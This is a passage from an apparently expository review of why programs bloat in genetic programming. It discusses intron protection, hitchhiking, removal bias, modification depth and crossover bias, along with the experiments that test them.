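Kocherovsky and Banzhaf (2025), in *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming*, tested the same restriction in another form of GP. Cartesian GP stores a program as a fixed-length list of nodes, each with a function and the addresses of its inputs. Standard crossover can split a node, so an offspring may combine a function from one parent with inputs chosen for a different function in the other. Kocherovsky and Banzhaf compared versions of crossover that can split nodes with versions that keep them whole. They ran each method 50 times on each of ten curve-fitting problems, for 6,000 generations per run. Keeping nodes whole generally led to better programs.

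The stored program in this experiment had a fixed length, so idle code could not accumulate without limit. The experiment therefore does not test the protective explanation of bloat, which Kocherovsky and Banzhaf still describe as a prominent theory. But the result suggests that a designer can get some of the benefit of protection by changing the operator instead of letting programs fill with idle code.

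### The 1995 compression experiment

Nordin and Banzhaf looked for padding and compression in the polynomial-fitting run for which they devised the no-operation test. The programs ran on a *register machine*, whose memory cells are called registers. Each instruction added, subtracted or multiplied two values and stored the result in a register. One value had to come from a register, and the other could be a small constant.

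The population had 2,000 programs. Crossover chose two points in each of two parents and swapped the instructions between those points. Mutation flipped individual bits. Selection was proportional to fitness, though Nordin and Banzhaf report that other selection methods gave the same general results.

Between generations 2 and 7, the average error fell rapidly and the lengths changed little. Effective length fell only as the improvement slowed, and absolute length then grew exponentially. This order of events fits the equation. Differences in f determine which programs spread when some are much more accurate than others, but differences in C_e/C_a matter more when most programs are about equally accurate.

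Nordin and Banzhaf also plotted the effects of crossover in each generation. Throughout the run, the two most common results by far were that the program's fitness didn't change or that its error more than doubled. Crossovers with no effect became more common over time. Destructive crossovers became rarer after generation 15, as the ratio of absolute to effective length rose.

These results fit the protective argument, but they do not prove that protection caused the growth. Programs could fill with idle code for an unrelated reason, for example because long programs are far more numerous than short ones. More cuts would still fall on idle code, and destructive crossovers would still become rarer.

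The average error kept falling while absolute length grew. A population's average includes the offspring that crossover has just ruined, so it improves when there are fewer of them, even if the best program does not improve. The falling average is therefore not enough to show that the growth was useful.

The fall in effective length is stronger evidence, because a theory that concerns only the number of long programs does not obviously explain why working code would shrink. But Nordin and Banzhaf presented the run as an example, on a single problem, and a better solution may have happened to be shorter. In the trees that Banzhaf and Bakurov studied in 2024, the exact phenotypes kept growing slowly after the first few generations.

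The equation also treats all idle code as safe to replace, whereas the experiment's no-operation test counts any instruction that is safe to delete. In a linear program, crossover can insert an instruction that overwrites a register the working code needs later, even if the instructions around it are idle. Some of the idle code counted in the experiment was therefore less protective than the equation implies.

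Crossover raises a similar problem because it swaps the stretch between two random points, which tends to be longer in a longer program. An instruction in the exact middle falls inside that stretch about half the time, whether the program has 20 instructions or 2,000, so adding equal numbers of introns on both sides does not protect it. Adding introns on one side does help, because it leaves the instruction close to an end, where the stretch is less likely to include it. Protection in this system therefore depended on the position of the introns as well as their number, so C_e/C_a is only a rough guide to the risk.

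The exponential growth also fits the equation poorly, since protection alone should add a roughly constant amount of code per generation. But average program length in the published curves stayed below 700 bits, or about 22 instructions, and exponential growth is hard to distinguish from other kinds of accelerating growth over such a small range. Nordin and Banzhaf add that absolute length continued to grow exponentially in longer runs, but they give no figures. If it did, something besides this form of protection probably contributed.

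A more direct test would reduce the damage crossover does and measure whether programs then grow more slowly. Nordin and Banzhaf tried different selection methods, a size penalty and a tighter size limit, but did not report a comparison with a less destructive crossover.

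## What protection means and whether selection can favour it

Nordin and Banzhaf write that a program can "protect itself" from crossover, for instance by adding introns. The phrase can mean at least four things, only one of which describes introns well.

The least demanding kind of protection is *dilution*, in which idle code takes cuts that would otherwise have landed on working code. In *robustness*, crossover hits working code, but the program still works about as well as before. A part *preserves itself* if it keeps its place in the program even though the program performs worse with it than without it. A program resists change by *foresight* if it contains some information about the coming change and behaves differently because of that information.

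Introns protect working code by making it a smaller share of the program, so that a cut is less likely to hit it. A cut that lands in an intron leaves the working code intact but replaces part of the intron with a piece of some other program. After enough such cuts, nothing of the original intron may be left. The protection therefore benefits the working code, or the program as a whole, and padding with any other contents would have provided it equally well.

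A program can be robust without idle code. Piszcz and Soule (2006), in *Dynamics of Evolutionary Robustness*, compare two programs that compute the sine of x. One is 2 tan(x/2) / (tan²(x/2) + 1), which is exact. The other approximates the sine with six terms of a standard series, x − x³/3! + … − x¹¹/11!. Changing the leading 2 of the first formula to a 3 multiplies every output by 1.5. Deleting the last term of the series, which is working code because it affects the result, changes the output by less than 0.01 for any x between −3.14 and 3.14.

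Self-preservation is a poor description of what introns do. Inviable code has no content of its own to preserve, and it doesn't lower the program's score. In the earlier comparison, the padded program B as a whole left more intact offspring than the more accurate program A, so the padding did not spread at B's expense.

"Foresight" is an even less accurate description of what introns do. Crossover acts on stored code between executions, and the program's inputs contain no information about it, so no condition in the program can depend on where the next cut will fall. Introns are therefore a poor precedent for the versions of gradient hacking in which part of a network anticipates its own training.

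### Selection on how offspring turn out

*Direct selection* acts on a program's own output. A program with a smaller error wins more tournaments, whether or not it contains padding. *Indirect selection* acts on how well a program's offspring perform. Padding can become more common this way if the descendants of padded programs are more likely to still work.

The strength of indirect selection is limited by how often variation ruins offspring. Let u be the share of an unprotected program's offspring that variation ruins. Perfect protection would raise the intact share from 1 − u to 1, multiplying the number of intact offspring by 1/(1 − u). If variation ruins one offspring in a thousand, the advantage is about 0.1%, and a rival whose score is 1% better will outbreed the perfectly protected program. With the crossover rates used earlier, u is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and perfect protection multiplies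 the intact offspring by about 3.6. Indirect selection is usually weak because variation is usually rare, but GP is unusual in producing about nine in ten offspring by crossover.

Altenberg (2015) gives a general form of this ceiling in *Fundamental Properties of the Evolution of Mutational Robustness*. If each of L sites in a genome mutates independently with probability μ, a fraction (1 − μ)^L of offspring have no mutations. At equilibrium, the population's average fitness divided by that of its fittest type must lie between this fraction and 1. With 1,000 sites and a mutation rate of one in 100,000, the lower limit is 0.99, so robustness can recover at most 1% of fitness. Altenberg also shows that robustness cannot evolve under "house of cards" mutation, in which a mutant bears no relation to its parent, because offspring then do not inherit whatever protected the parent.

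Selection can favour protection only when the population contains both protected and unprotected types, so a high rate of variation is not enough by itself. Van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen, in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, simulated RNA molecules of 18 letters, each with 54 possible single-letter mutations. They used a set of 51,028 sequences that all fold into the same shape. On average, 12.0 of a sequence's 54 mutations led to another sequence in the set. Selection favoured only the shape, yet evolving populations settled on sequences with about 15.7 such mutations, as the theory had predicted.

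The full effect appeared only when population size times mutation rate reached about 500. When that product is far below 1, nearly every molecule has the same sequence. Occasionally a harmless mutant replaces the others by chance, so the population drifts without favouring robust sequences. *The Effect of Recombination on the Neutral Evolution of Genetic Robustness* (2008) found that recombination also concentrates populations where harmless mutations are common, and that this requires a product above 1. *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007) applies the same theory to proteins evolved in the laboratory. If crossover is counted as mutation, a GP run with 500 programs and 90% crossover has a product of 450. This comparison is loose because crossover changes much more than one letter, but it gives no reason to think GP populations are too small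 for indirect selection.

Altenberg proved that populations tend towards robustness in networks of equally fit types where each mutation is as likely as its reverse, but also constructed counterexamples without that symmetry. If mutation leads mostly towards fragile types, the population can end up less robust than the average type.

*Selective Pressures on Genomes in Molecular Evolution*, a study of digital organisms, distinguishes selection for neutrality from two other pressures that act on genome length. The protective explanation of bloat links neutrality to length, because adding idle nodes is an easy way to increase the number of harmless changes that can be made to a GP program.

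### Perfect programs that die out

Piszcz and Soule tested whether indirect selection can outweigh direct selection in an ordinary GP run. They placed their two intron-free sine programs, of 15 and 36 nodes, in populations of 500 and ran evolution for 5,000 generations. Both programs had perfect scores, so direct selection could not favour any other program over them. Yet in many runs much larger programs replaced them, some with worse scores. Across 100 runs, the best program in the final generation averaged about 400 nodes.

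In another set of runs, the best few programs were copied unchanged into each new generation, so those copies did not go through crossover. Without this copying, the final best program had an average fitness of 0.86 and an average size of 395 nodes. With five programs copied each generation, the averages were 0.98 and 70 nodes.

A perfect score was evidently not enough to keep a program in the population when crossover could ruin its offspring. The experiments are weaker evidence of why the winners were large, because Piszcz and Soule inferred robustness from size and did not measure how often the offspring of large programs still worked. The fall from 395 nodes to 70 is also partly an artefact, because the best program has 15 nodes wherever a 15-node seed survives, however large the others grow. In one run that Piszcz and Soule print, the two seeds held the top two places to the end, while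 seven of the other eight programs in the top ten had grown past 460 nodes.

They also varied the limit on tree depth. Programs of 15 nodes, which they took to be the seed, filled 99.9% of the top 50 places at a maximum depth of 3 but only 45% at a depth of 12. Deeper trees have more room for both padding and rival solutions to the problem.

### Can idle code profit from the cuts it takes?

In 1994 Altenberg had raised a more basic difficulty. Idle code does not affect a program's score, so a piece of it can become common only while it is linked to useful code, meaning that the two are in the same program and crossover passes them on together. Idle code protects useful code by being cut in its place, but the cut replaces some of the idle code with code from elsewhere. The useful code then passes to offspring without the piece that was replaced. Crossover therefore breaks the link that lets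 idle code spread just when the idle code provides protection. The more cuts idle code absorbs, the sooner any given piece of it is lost.

One reply is that, under effective fitness, the unit that spreads is the whole padded program, whatever its inviable part contains. Suppose a program has 30 working nodes and 270 idle ones, and a cut removes 12 of the idle nodes and inserts 8. The 12 nodes gain nothing, as Altenberg argued. But the offspring has the same 30 working nodes and 266 idle ones, so the next cut will still miss the working code about 90% of the time. The offspring has inherited nearly as much padding in the same place, for example beneath a multiplication by zero, where any code that lands becomes padding too.

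The broken links slow growth more when each cut replaces more of the program. In the earlier example of programs with 200 and 400 nodes, protection raised the mean length by about 3 nodes in a generation if offspring kept their parent's full length. Suppose crossover replaces a tenth of the program, on average, with a piece from a mate of unrelated size. Offspring then keep about nine tenths of their parent's difference from the mean, so the mean rises by about 2.7 nodes. Cuts in trees tend to be small, because more than half the nodes are leaves when every function takes two inputs. In tree GP, then, the objection means that protection lengthens programs somewhat more slowly, but it does not refute the protective account.

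The reply works only if incoming code is harmless wherever it lands in the padding. Inviable code guarantees this, but code like + (X − X) does not, so Altenberg's objection still largely applies to it. The reply also requires that offspring resemble their parents in length, and that crossover be frequent and harmful enough for the difference in survival to matter. Accepting it means giving up the idea that an intron protects itself. Altenberg's objection requires the unit of selection to be the particular piece of code. In that case, the benefits of padding in general are irrelevant, because a piece that has left the program doesn't benefit from the program's later success.

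### Hitchhiking and drift

Altenberg gave two alternative explanations in which idle code has no protective function. One is *hitchhiking*, in which useless code becomes common because it happens to be in the same program as useful code.

Tackett looked for hitchhikers on a test problem in which only five expressions earned credit, so he knew how much every piece of code contributed. He ranked the pieces chiefly by the average fitness of the programs that contained them. In a run that never reached the best solution, only two of the nine top-ranked pieces contributed anything, and he called hitchhiking "rampant". The useless pieces reached their high averages later than the useful ones, often when few copies of them were left. In a second run, the population reached the best solution, which allowed no extra code, and the useless pieces among the top nine were gone within about six generations.

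Hitchhiking can make programs grow because crossover seldom transfers a useful piece of code alone. Suppose a useful piece S lies five levels below the root of its program. Crossover transfers all of S if it picks the top node of S or any of the five nodes above it, but picking any of those five also transfers extra code. If S improves the program that receives it, selection spreads S along with any extra code that came with it.

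Tackett preferred this explanation to protection after trying *brood recombination*, which keeps only the best of each brood, as in Altenberg's brood selection. Programs grew faster with it in the first few generations, whereas they should have grown more slowly if padding was protective, because removing damaged offspring makes protection less valuable. The test is confounded, though, because choosing among siblings adds a round of selection, and programs in his runs grew more when selection was stronger. Those generations may also have been too early for protection to matter, since in Nordin and Banzhaf's run absolute length began to grow rapidly only after improvement had slowed.

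Hitchhiking does not easily explain late growth, because it requires new improvements for code to spread with, and bloat continues after improvements have become rare. By then, most differences in fitness arise because crossover damages some offspring and not others. This makes it hard to tell whether code became common because it happened to be in the undamaged offspring or because it helped protect them.

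The other alternative is upward drift from a lower bound on size. A program must have at least one node but has no natural upper limit, so sizes that vary at random from a small start have more room to grow than to shrink. Tackett describes Altenberg's conjecture as one in which bloat is neutral and comes from asymmetries in recombination. This implies that programs should grow without any selection, which Tackett did not find. The size equation also counts against the simplest version of drift, because symmetric crossover leaves the expected mean size unchanged. A floor at one node can therefore produce many short programs and a few very long ones, but it cannot raise the average by itself. The average rises only if the operator adds more than it removes or selection works against the shortest programs.

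An example in Altenberg's 2015 paper shows how strong such selection at the edge can be. In it, 64 types are arranged in a row, and each can mutate only into its neighbours. The type at one end is lethal and the other 63 are equally fit. Only one of the 63 can mutate into the lethal type, yet at equilibrium the types farthest from the lethal end are about 20 times as common as those close to it. If very short programs nearly always fail, a population of programs could move away from them in the same way.

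### Code that spreads on its own account

Hitchhikers look valuable because of the code around them. Altenberg (1994), in *The Evolution of Evolvability in Genetic Programming*, separated two properties of a block of code. Its *schema fitness* is the average fitness of the programs that contain it. Its *constructional fitness* is higher the more often crossover improves another program by adding the block to it. A hitchhiker can have high schema fitness but no constructional fitness.

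Altenberg treated blocks of code as replicators. Crossover copies them into new programs, and the blocks that most often improve those programs end up with the most copies. A population can therefore fill with code that makes further improvement more likely, even though selection depends only on current scores. He called this the evolution of evolvability.

He predicted that the effect may reverse as a population matures. Suppose adding block P improves 5% of programs, leaves 35% unchanged and ruins the rest, while adding block Q improves none and leaves 90% unchanged. Early in a run, an improved program may leave 20 copies, an unchanged program one and a ruined program none. Each transfer of P then yields 0.05 × 20 + 0.35 = 1.35 copies on average, and each transfer of Q yields 0.9. Later, when P no longer improves any programs, it yields only 0.35, so selection favours Q. The population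 thus shifts from innovative code to conservative code, which seldom harms or improves a program.

This is the closest GP comes to a part that spreads on its own account. But Q does not harm its host by spreading, and it need not be an intron. Idle code can also do harm when it moves, because subtree crossover always removes the code that was there before. If an intron replaces working code, the program is still ruined.

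The protective account also predicts conservative programs, so finding them late in a run does not show which account is right. Experiments on genetic algorithms support the trade-off. According to the review *Evolvability in Evolutionary Computation*, Wu and Lindsay found that introns inserted by hand made existing blocks more stable but slowed the discovery of new ones. Whether this helped depended on the problem.

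The review also distinguishes introns between useful blocks from introns beneath the working code. Introns between blocks make a cut more likely to separate two blocks than to split one, so crossover can still recombine whole blocks. Introns beneath the working code make a cut more likely to change nothing. According to the review, introns seem to do more harm in tree GP than in linear GP because subtree crossover builds and passes on mostly this second kind.

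## Explanations of growth that do not need protection

Hitchhiking and drift were early attempts to explain bloat without giving introns a protective role. Between 1997 and 2007, researchers proposed four more mechanisms. Under symmetric crossover, each must be consistent with the size equation, in which average size can change only through selection.

### What the size equation requires

According to the size equation, the expected mean size of the next generation is the average of the current program sizes, each weighted by that program's chance of selection. Suppose a population has three programs, with sizes 10, 20 and 30 and fitnesses 1, 2 and 2. The mean size is 20. Under fitness-proportional selection, a program's chance of selection is its fitness divided by the total fitness of 5.

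| Size | Fitness | Chance of selection | Size × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.4 | 8 |
| 30 | 2 | 0.4 | 12 |

The last column adds up to 22, so the mean should rise by two nodes. The longest program scores no better than the middle one, so the growth comes entirely from the shortest program's poor score. If the fitnesses were 2, 2 and 1 instead, the mean would fall to 18. If they were 1, 2 and 1, selection would favour the middle program, but the mean would stay at 20. Growth therefore requires a positive correlation between size and selection, and it isn't enough for selection to favour some sizes over others.

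This is a special case of a theorem that George Price published in 1970, which applies to any measurable trait in any population under selection. For program size, with f as fitness and f̄ as its average, it reads

change in mean size = Cov(f, ℓ) / f̄ + E[f × Δℓ] / f̄

Cov(f, ℓ) is the covariance of fitness and size, which is positive when larger programs tend to be fitter. Δℓ is the average difference in size between a parent and its offspring. Symmetric crossover makes this second term zero on average, because one offspring gains what the other loses. Operators that add more code than they remove make it positive, and can lengthen programs without any selection. In the example, the shortest program is 10 nodes below the mean size and 2/3 below the mean fitness of 5/3, so the product is 20/3. The longest is 10 nodes above the mean size and 1/3 above the mean fitness, which gives 10/3. The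 middle program has the mean size, so its product is zero. The three products average 10/3, and dividing by 5/3 gives the same two nodes. Covariant parsimony pressure, a method of size control, uses this covariance to set the penalty on length.

Protection takes one generation to produce the correlation between size and fitness that the equation requires. Padding does not change a program's own score, but if crossover ruins the offspring of short programs more often than those of long ones, the next generation will contain relatively few short programs with good scores. Selection then increases the average program length. The four mechanisms below produce the same correlation in other ways.

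### More long programs than short ones

Langdon and Poli (1997), in *Fitness Causes Bloat*, argued that programs grow because any given behaviour has many more long versions than short ones. Their argument assumes a fixed fitness function and a search that has mostly stopped finding improvements. Selection then rejects programs that are worse than the current ones, and the search wanders among equally good programs, most of which are long.

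A small count illustrates the imbalance. Suppose programs can contain x, the constant 1 and the four arithmetic functions, with protected division.

| Nodes | Possible programs | Programs that always return x | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| 5 | 256 | 30 | 12% |

The three-node versions are x × 1, 1 × x and x / 1. The five-node versions include x + (1 − 1) and (x + 1) − 1. All 34 programs would get the same score on any task.

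The proportion of programs that compute any particular function falls at first, but Langdon reports that above a certain size it no longer depends on length. A proof supports this for linear GP, and experiments support it for trees. Beyond that size, the number of programs with a given behaviour grows as fast as the total number of programs. In the example, two more nodes eventually multiply the total by about 32.

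The size equation rules out the simplest version of this explanation, in which crossover draws programs from the space of all programs in proportion to their numbers. Without selection, crossover leaves mean program size unchanged, so the abundance of long programs can matter only by affecting which offspring survive. The program x × 1, for example, has 30 equivalents with five nodes and only one with a single node. A single crossover can't reach all of these, but a change that preserves behaviour is still more likely to add code than to remove it. Selection keeps the offspring whose behaviour is preserved, so the survivors tend to be longer than their parents.

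Langdon and Poli compared runs with and without fitness-based selection of parents on the Santa Fe trail problem, in which a program steers a simulated ant along a broken trail of food. They concluded that selection on fitness caused programs to grow. In a companion paper, they reached the same conclusion for runs that used mutation, and supported it with Price's theorem.

Like Tackett's comparisons, these are evidence against drift alone as the cause of growth. They do not show that the abundance of long programs is a better explanation than others that rely on selection, including protection, because all of these predict that growth will stop when selection does. The mutation runs are more informative because programs grew without any exchange of code between parents, so an explanation that depends on such an exchange cannot account for every case of bloat.

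Langdon, Soule and colleagues (1999), in *The Evolution of Size and Shape*, tested the protective explanation in several experiments and judged it incomplete. They attributed bloat mainly to the fact that the number of possible programs increases exponentially with program size. Because this increase does not depend on crossover, they expected growth in any search that uses variable-length programs and is not biased against growth.

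Their account also applies to the shape of trees. A tree of a given size can be bushy, with many short branches, or stringy, with a few long ones, and some shapes are far more common than others among possible trees. If the search moves at random among equally fit programs, it should drift towards the common shapes. Langdon and colleagues found that a simple random-walk model of this kind could predict the shape of evolved programs. Protection alone would not obviously lead to those shapes.

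On this account, introns are a by-product of growth. All 30 five-node programs that return x contain code that could be removed without changing the output. A population that drifts towards longer programs with the same behaviour will accumulate idle code whether or not that code protects anything.

### Harmless cuts remove small pieces

Soule and Foster, who distinguished inoperative from inviable code, proposed a mechanism they called *removal bias*. It requires inviable code, but not to protect working code from cuts.

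Everything below an inviable node is also inviable, so inviable code usually sits low in the tree, where subtrees are small. A crossover that replaces an inviable subtree is harmless, and the replacement can come from anywhere in the other parent, including near its root. Harmless crossovers therefore insert, on average, a larger subtree than they remove.

Suppose every program in a population is the same full binary tree with 15 nodes. The tree has one subtree of 15 nodes (the whole program), two of 7, four of 3 and eight of 1, so the average subtree has 49/15 = 3.27 nodes. Suppose also that one of the three-node subtrees at the bottom is inviable and that any cut elsewhere ruins the program.

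| Place of the cut | Chance | Average removed | Average inserted | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the inviable subtree | 20% | 1.67 | 3.27 | +1.6 |
| Elsewhere | 80% | 3.67 | 3.27 | −0.4 |

The undamaged offspring average 16.6 nodes and the ruined ones 14.6. The offspring as a whole still average 15, because the gains and losses cancel (0.2 × 1.6 = 0.8 × 0.4). Selection then removes the ruined programs, which raises the mean.

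Growth from this source continues as the inviable part expands, but doesn't accelerate. The average subtree size in a tree equals the average number of nodes on the path from the root to a node, counting both ends, because each node belongs to one subtree for every node on that path. Suppose nearly all of a program is one inviable subtree, with five working nodes on the path above it. For almost every node, the path from the program's root is five nodes longer than the path from the top of the inviable part, so a subtree taken from anywhere in the program is on average about five nodes larger than one taken from inside the inviable part. Each harmless crossover adds about five nodes on average, whether the program has ten thousand nodes or a million.

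Removal bias can be tested separately from protection by making crossover always insert a piece of the same size as the one it removes. This would eliminate removal bias, but introns would still absorb cuts. Another test is to compare the sizes of the branches that harmful and harmless crossovers remove. Soule and Heckendorn later measured these sizes.

Removal bias has a counterpart in linear programs. A crossover can harmlessly remove only a stretch of code that fits between working instructions, but it can insert a stretch of any length there. The comparison is imperfect because, as with the register machine, inserted instructions may overwrite a value the program still needs.

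### Deep changes do less harm

In 2003, Luke proposed a model that needs no inviable code. Its main variable is the depth of the *modification point*, the place where crossover or mutation changes the tree. The farther this point is from the root, the less likely the change is to hurt the offspring's chances of surviving into the next generation.

Programs built from AND and OR show why depth might matter. If B changes in A AND B, the result changes only when A is true, so if A is true half the time, half of the changes in B have no effect on the result. When every function on the way up blocks half of the changes, a change one level below the root reaches the output half the time, and a change five levels below reaches it about 3% of the time. Arithmetic can have a similar effect. In ((a + b)/2 + c)/2, raising c by 1 raises the result by 0.5, but raising a by 1 raises it by only 0.25. Some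 functions do not weaken changes. An exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, passes on every change in either input alone, so a program made only of exclusive-ors would be equally fragile at every depth.

Deep points also have small subtrees beneath them. The 15-node tree illustrates the consequence, this time with no inviable code. The survival chances in the last column are invented, and the average inserted piece again has 3.27 nodes.

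| Depth of the cut | Possible points | Nodes removed | Average change in size | Chance that the offspring survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the root) | 1 | 15 | −11.7 | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 7 | −3.7 | 10% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | +0.3 | 20% |
| 3 (the leaves) | 8 | 1 | +2.3 | 40% |

About 28% of the offspring survive, and most of those had lost a single leaf. The survivors average 16.6 nodes, the same as in the removal-bias example. Small removals are safer in both cases. Removal bias can be seen as the special case in which a change is either harmless or fatal.

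Luke's model also has a second route to growth. Modification depth was strongly correlated with the size of the removed subtree and with the size of the parent, since a point can be far from the root only in a tall tree. If deep changes are safer, the offspring of large trees survive more often. As in the protective account, large programs lose fewer offspring, but here the code changed deep in the tree is working code with little influence on the result, so the protection is closer to robustness than to dilution.

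Luke argued in 2000 that larger trees should be expected to contain more inviable code, and that introns are a symptom of growth rather than its cause. A simple calculation makes this plausible. Suppose each step down from the root has a 2% chance of entering a branch that an invalidator has disabled. The probability that a node is inviable is then 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, five levels down and about 64% fifty levels down. The share of inviable code therefore rises as trees get taller, even though the chance at each step stays the same and nothing selects for introns.

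If Luke is right, trees should keep growing even when inviable code is prevented from spreading, an intervention he tried in 2000. The survival of offspring should also depend on the depth of a change, even among changes to working code. The model applies only to trees. A list of instructions has no root from which to measure depth, so the model cannot explain why linear programs also bloat.

### Crossover keeps producing tiny programs

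Stephen Dignum and Riccardo Poli proposed the fourth mechanism, *crossover bias*, in 2007. Crossover by itself doesn't change the average size of programs, but it produces many very small ones and a few very large ones. The small ones usually can't solve the problem, so selection discards them and the average rises. Crossover then makes more small programs, and the process repeats. Their explanation adds selection to Altenberg's older idea that programs grow away from a lower limit on size.

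Poli, Langdon and Dignum (2006), in *On the Limiting Distribution of Program Sizes in Tree-based Genetic Programming*, had worked out the spread of sizes that a population approaches under crossover alone. If every function takes two inputs, a program with n functions has 2n + 1 nodes, and the probability of that size is

Pr(n) = (1 − 2p) × C(2n + 1, n) × (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹ × pⁿ

C(2n + 1, n) is the number of ways of choosing n items from 2n + 1, and the average program size determines the constant p. The formula assumes that repeated crossover breaks up any relation between the parts of a tree. The resulting trees resemble trees built node by node, where each node is a function with probability p and a leaf otherwise, except that the probability of each size is also multiplied by a factor proportional to that size. The three researchers inferred this factor from an earlier result for functions with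 one input and did not prove the general formula. In their experiments, the formula closely matched program sizes in populations of 100,000 after 500 generations without selection.

Dignum and Poli, in *Crossover, Sampling, Bloat and the Harmful Effects of Size Limits*, ran twenty such populations in which every program began as a full tree with 15 nodes. After 500 generations, the average size across the runs was still 14.5, but the sizes had spread out as the formula predicts. For a mean of 15, p is about 0.358, which gives these shares:

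| Size in nodes | Share of the population |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 3 | 13% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 7 to 13 | 24% |
| 15 or more | 36% |

Single-node programs are the most common, although the initial population had none. They appear whenever crossover cuts the first parent at its root and takes a leaf from the second. In the first generation, the probability of this is 1/15 × 8/15, or 3.6%.

How fast programs grow depends on how many of the small ones fail. If all single-node programs failed and all others were equally fit, removing the single-node offspring of the first generation would raise the mean size from 15 nodes to 15.5. If the population had already spread out as in the table, removing them would raise it to 18.1. If programs with three and five nodes failed too, the mean would rise to 23.4. The last two figures overstate how fast programs grow in a real run, because selection acts in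 every generation and the population does not have hundreds of generations to spread out first.

The small programs also often recur, because there are few different ones. In an example with a mean size of about 27, Poli and colleagues calculated that any particular one-node program would appear once every 16 crossovers, and any particular three-node program once every 89.

Dignum and Poli used this repetition to isolate the mechanism. They gave every program the same fitness, whatever it did, but barred a program from becoming a parent once the run had produced it more than a set number of times. The rule mostly excluded short programs. Average size rose, and rose faster when they allowed fewer repeats. Programs grew much larger even when they allowed 200 repeats.

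In Dignum and Poli's experiment, a program's output had no effect on its survival, so protection of working code cannot explain the growth. The experiment shows that discarding small programs is enough to cause growth, as the size equation also implies. But Dignum and Poli imposed this penalty themselves, so the experiment does not show how much of the growth in an ordinary run comes from the failure of small programs.

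They also drew from the theory the surprising prediction that, with selection, a cap on program length should speed up growth at first, before programs reach the cap. They based this on the finding that a cap increased the number of very short programs on a problem without selection. They compared caps of 75, 100, 125 and 150 nodes with no cap on the problem of determining whether an even number of four inputs are true. In roughly the first 10 to 15 generations, the most common program length was higher with the smaller caps.

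This fits crossover bias, but caps can also favour long programs in another way. Poli and colleagues explain in the *Field Guide* that many GP systems respond to an oversized offspring by copying its parent into the next generation instead. Long parents produce most of the oversized offspring, so these systems copy long programs more often. A test of crossover bias would have to exclude this effect, for example by giving oversized offspring a fitness of zero.

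In *The impact of population size on code growth in GP*, Poli, McPhee and Vanneschi (2008) proposed a refined version of the original theory to deal with two weaknesses. The original assumes a population large enough to contain programs of every relevant size, and it doesn't specify what makes short programs unfit.

The second weakness matters most late in a run. At a mean size of 100, the formula gives about 6% of the population as single-node programs and about 14% as programs of up to five nodes. If only programs below some fixed size fail, they become a smaller share of the offspring as the mean rises, although losing each one raises the mean by more. If the size below which programs fail rises with the mean, the pressure towards larger programs is much stronger. The theory cannot predict the rate of growth without specifying which programs are too short for the problem.

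The strength of the bias also depends on how many inputs the functions take. When every function takes one input, programs are chains, and the probability of a chain with ℓ nodes is ℓ × r^(ℓ − 1) × (1 − r)², where r = (μ − 1)/(μ + 1) and μ is the mean size. With a mean of 15, single-node programs make up 1.6% of the population, compared with 18% for binary trees. If linear GP resembles chains in this respect, crossover bias should contribute less to its bloat.

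### Which mechanisms leave room for protection

None of the four mechanisms rules out protection. Each explains why surviving programs tend to be longer, and several can operate in the same run.

Of these explanations, removal bias is the closest to protection. It requires that programs contain inviable code, which crossover can replace without harm, and that most cuts elsewhere do damage. Under these conditions, inviable code also reduces the share of cuts that hit working code, so protection and removal bias should occur together. Protection lengthens the average program because long parents have more intact offspring than short ones, while removal bias does so because intact offspring tend to be longer than their own parents.

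Starting with a population of identical programs separates removal bias from protection for one generation. If every parent is the same 15-node program, none has more padding than another, so protection cannot favour longer parents. Removal bias can still make the surviving offspring 1.6 nodes longer, as in the example above. Once crossover has produced programs of different sizes, protection can begin to favour the longer ones.

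In the other three mechanisms, introns are a by-product of growth. Because long programs are more abundant, a population moves towards longer versions of the same behaviour, most of which contain idle code. Modification depth makes trees taller, and tall trees have more places where an invalidator can disable a branch. Crossover bias puts only the shortest programs at a disadvantage, whatever the longer ones contain. Introns that arise in any of these ways can still protect working code by absorbing harmful cuts, but that protection is not why they spread. A high share of introns in a bloated population would therefore not be evidence that protection caused the bloat.

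The mechanisms also apply to different systems. Modification depth applies only to trees, and crossover bias in its original form applies only to systems that use crossover. Protection can operate on lists and under mutation, provided that each offspring receives a limited number of changes. The abundance of long programs applies most widely, since it depends only on variable length and a fixed fitness function. This generality makes it harder to test, because if a change of operator slows growth, the result can be attributed to a bias in the search without contradicting the general argument.

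## Experiments that separate the explanations

Most explanations of bloat predict that, in an ordinary run, programs fill with idle code and crossover does less damage as they do. To tell the explanations apart, researchers changed how variation works and measured whether programs then grew faster or slower. The table shows what each explanation, in its simplest form, predicts for four such changes.

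| Explanation | More node mutations, a fixed number per program | A parent replaces any damaged offspring | No crossover inside inviable code | A parent replaces any offspring that behaves like it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Faster growth | Slower growth | Slower growth | Growth continues |
| Removal bias | No change | Growth continues | Slower growth | Slower growth |
| Abundance of long programs | No change | Growth continues | Growth continues | Slower growth |
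| Modification depth | Faster growth | Growth continues | Growth continues | Slower growth |
| Crossover bias | No change | Growth continues | Growth continues | Growth continues |

A *node mutation* turns one node into another that takes the same number of inputs, such as a plus sign into a minus sign, so the program stays the same size. "Growth continues" means the change leaves the source of growth in place, although the rate may differ.

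Only the protection explanation predicts slower growth in the second column, but that intervention has a side effect that makes its result hard to interpret. Testing the explanation therefore takes several experiments considered together.

### A fixed number of mutations per program

Soule and Heckendorn (2002), in *An Analysis of the Causes of Code Growth in Genetic Programming*, increased the damage to programs without adding or removing any code. They gave each program a set number of node mutations and varied that number. They used four test problems, with a population of 800, 75 generations and 50 runs each.

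The set number is what makes the design informative. Suppose each offspring receives k mutations at random places. The chance that all of them miss the working code is about

(1 − C_e/C_a)^k

where C_e is the effective length and C_a the absolute length. Padding raises this chance because it lowers C_e/C_a. If each node instead mutates independently at a fixed rate, padding makes no difference, as calculated earlier. The table compares two programs that both have 30 working nodes and whose other nodes are all inviable.

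| Mutation scheme | Working code escapes, 300 nodes | Working code escapes, 600 nodes | Advantage of the longer program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per program | 90% | 95% | 6% |
| 5 per program | 59% | 77% | 31% |
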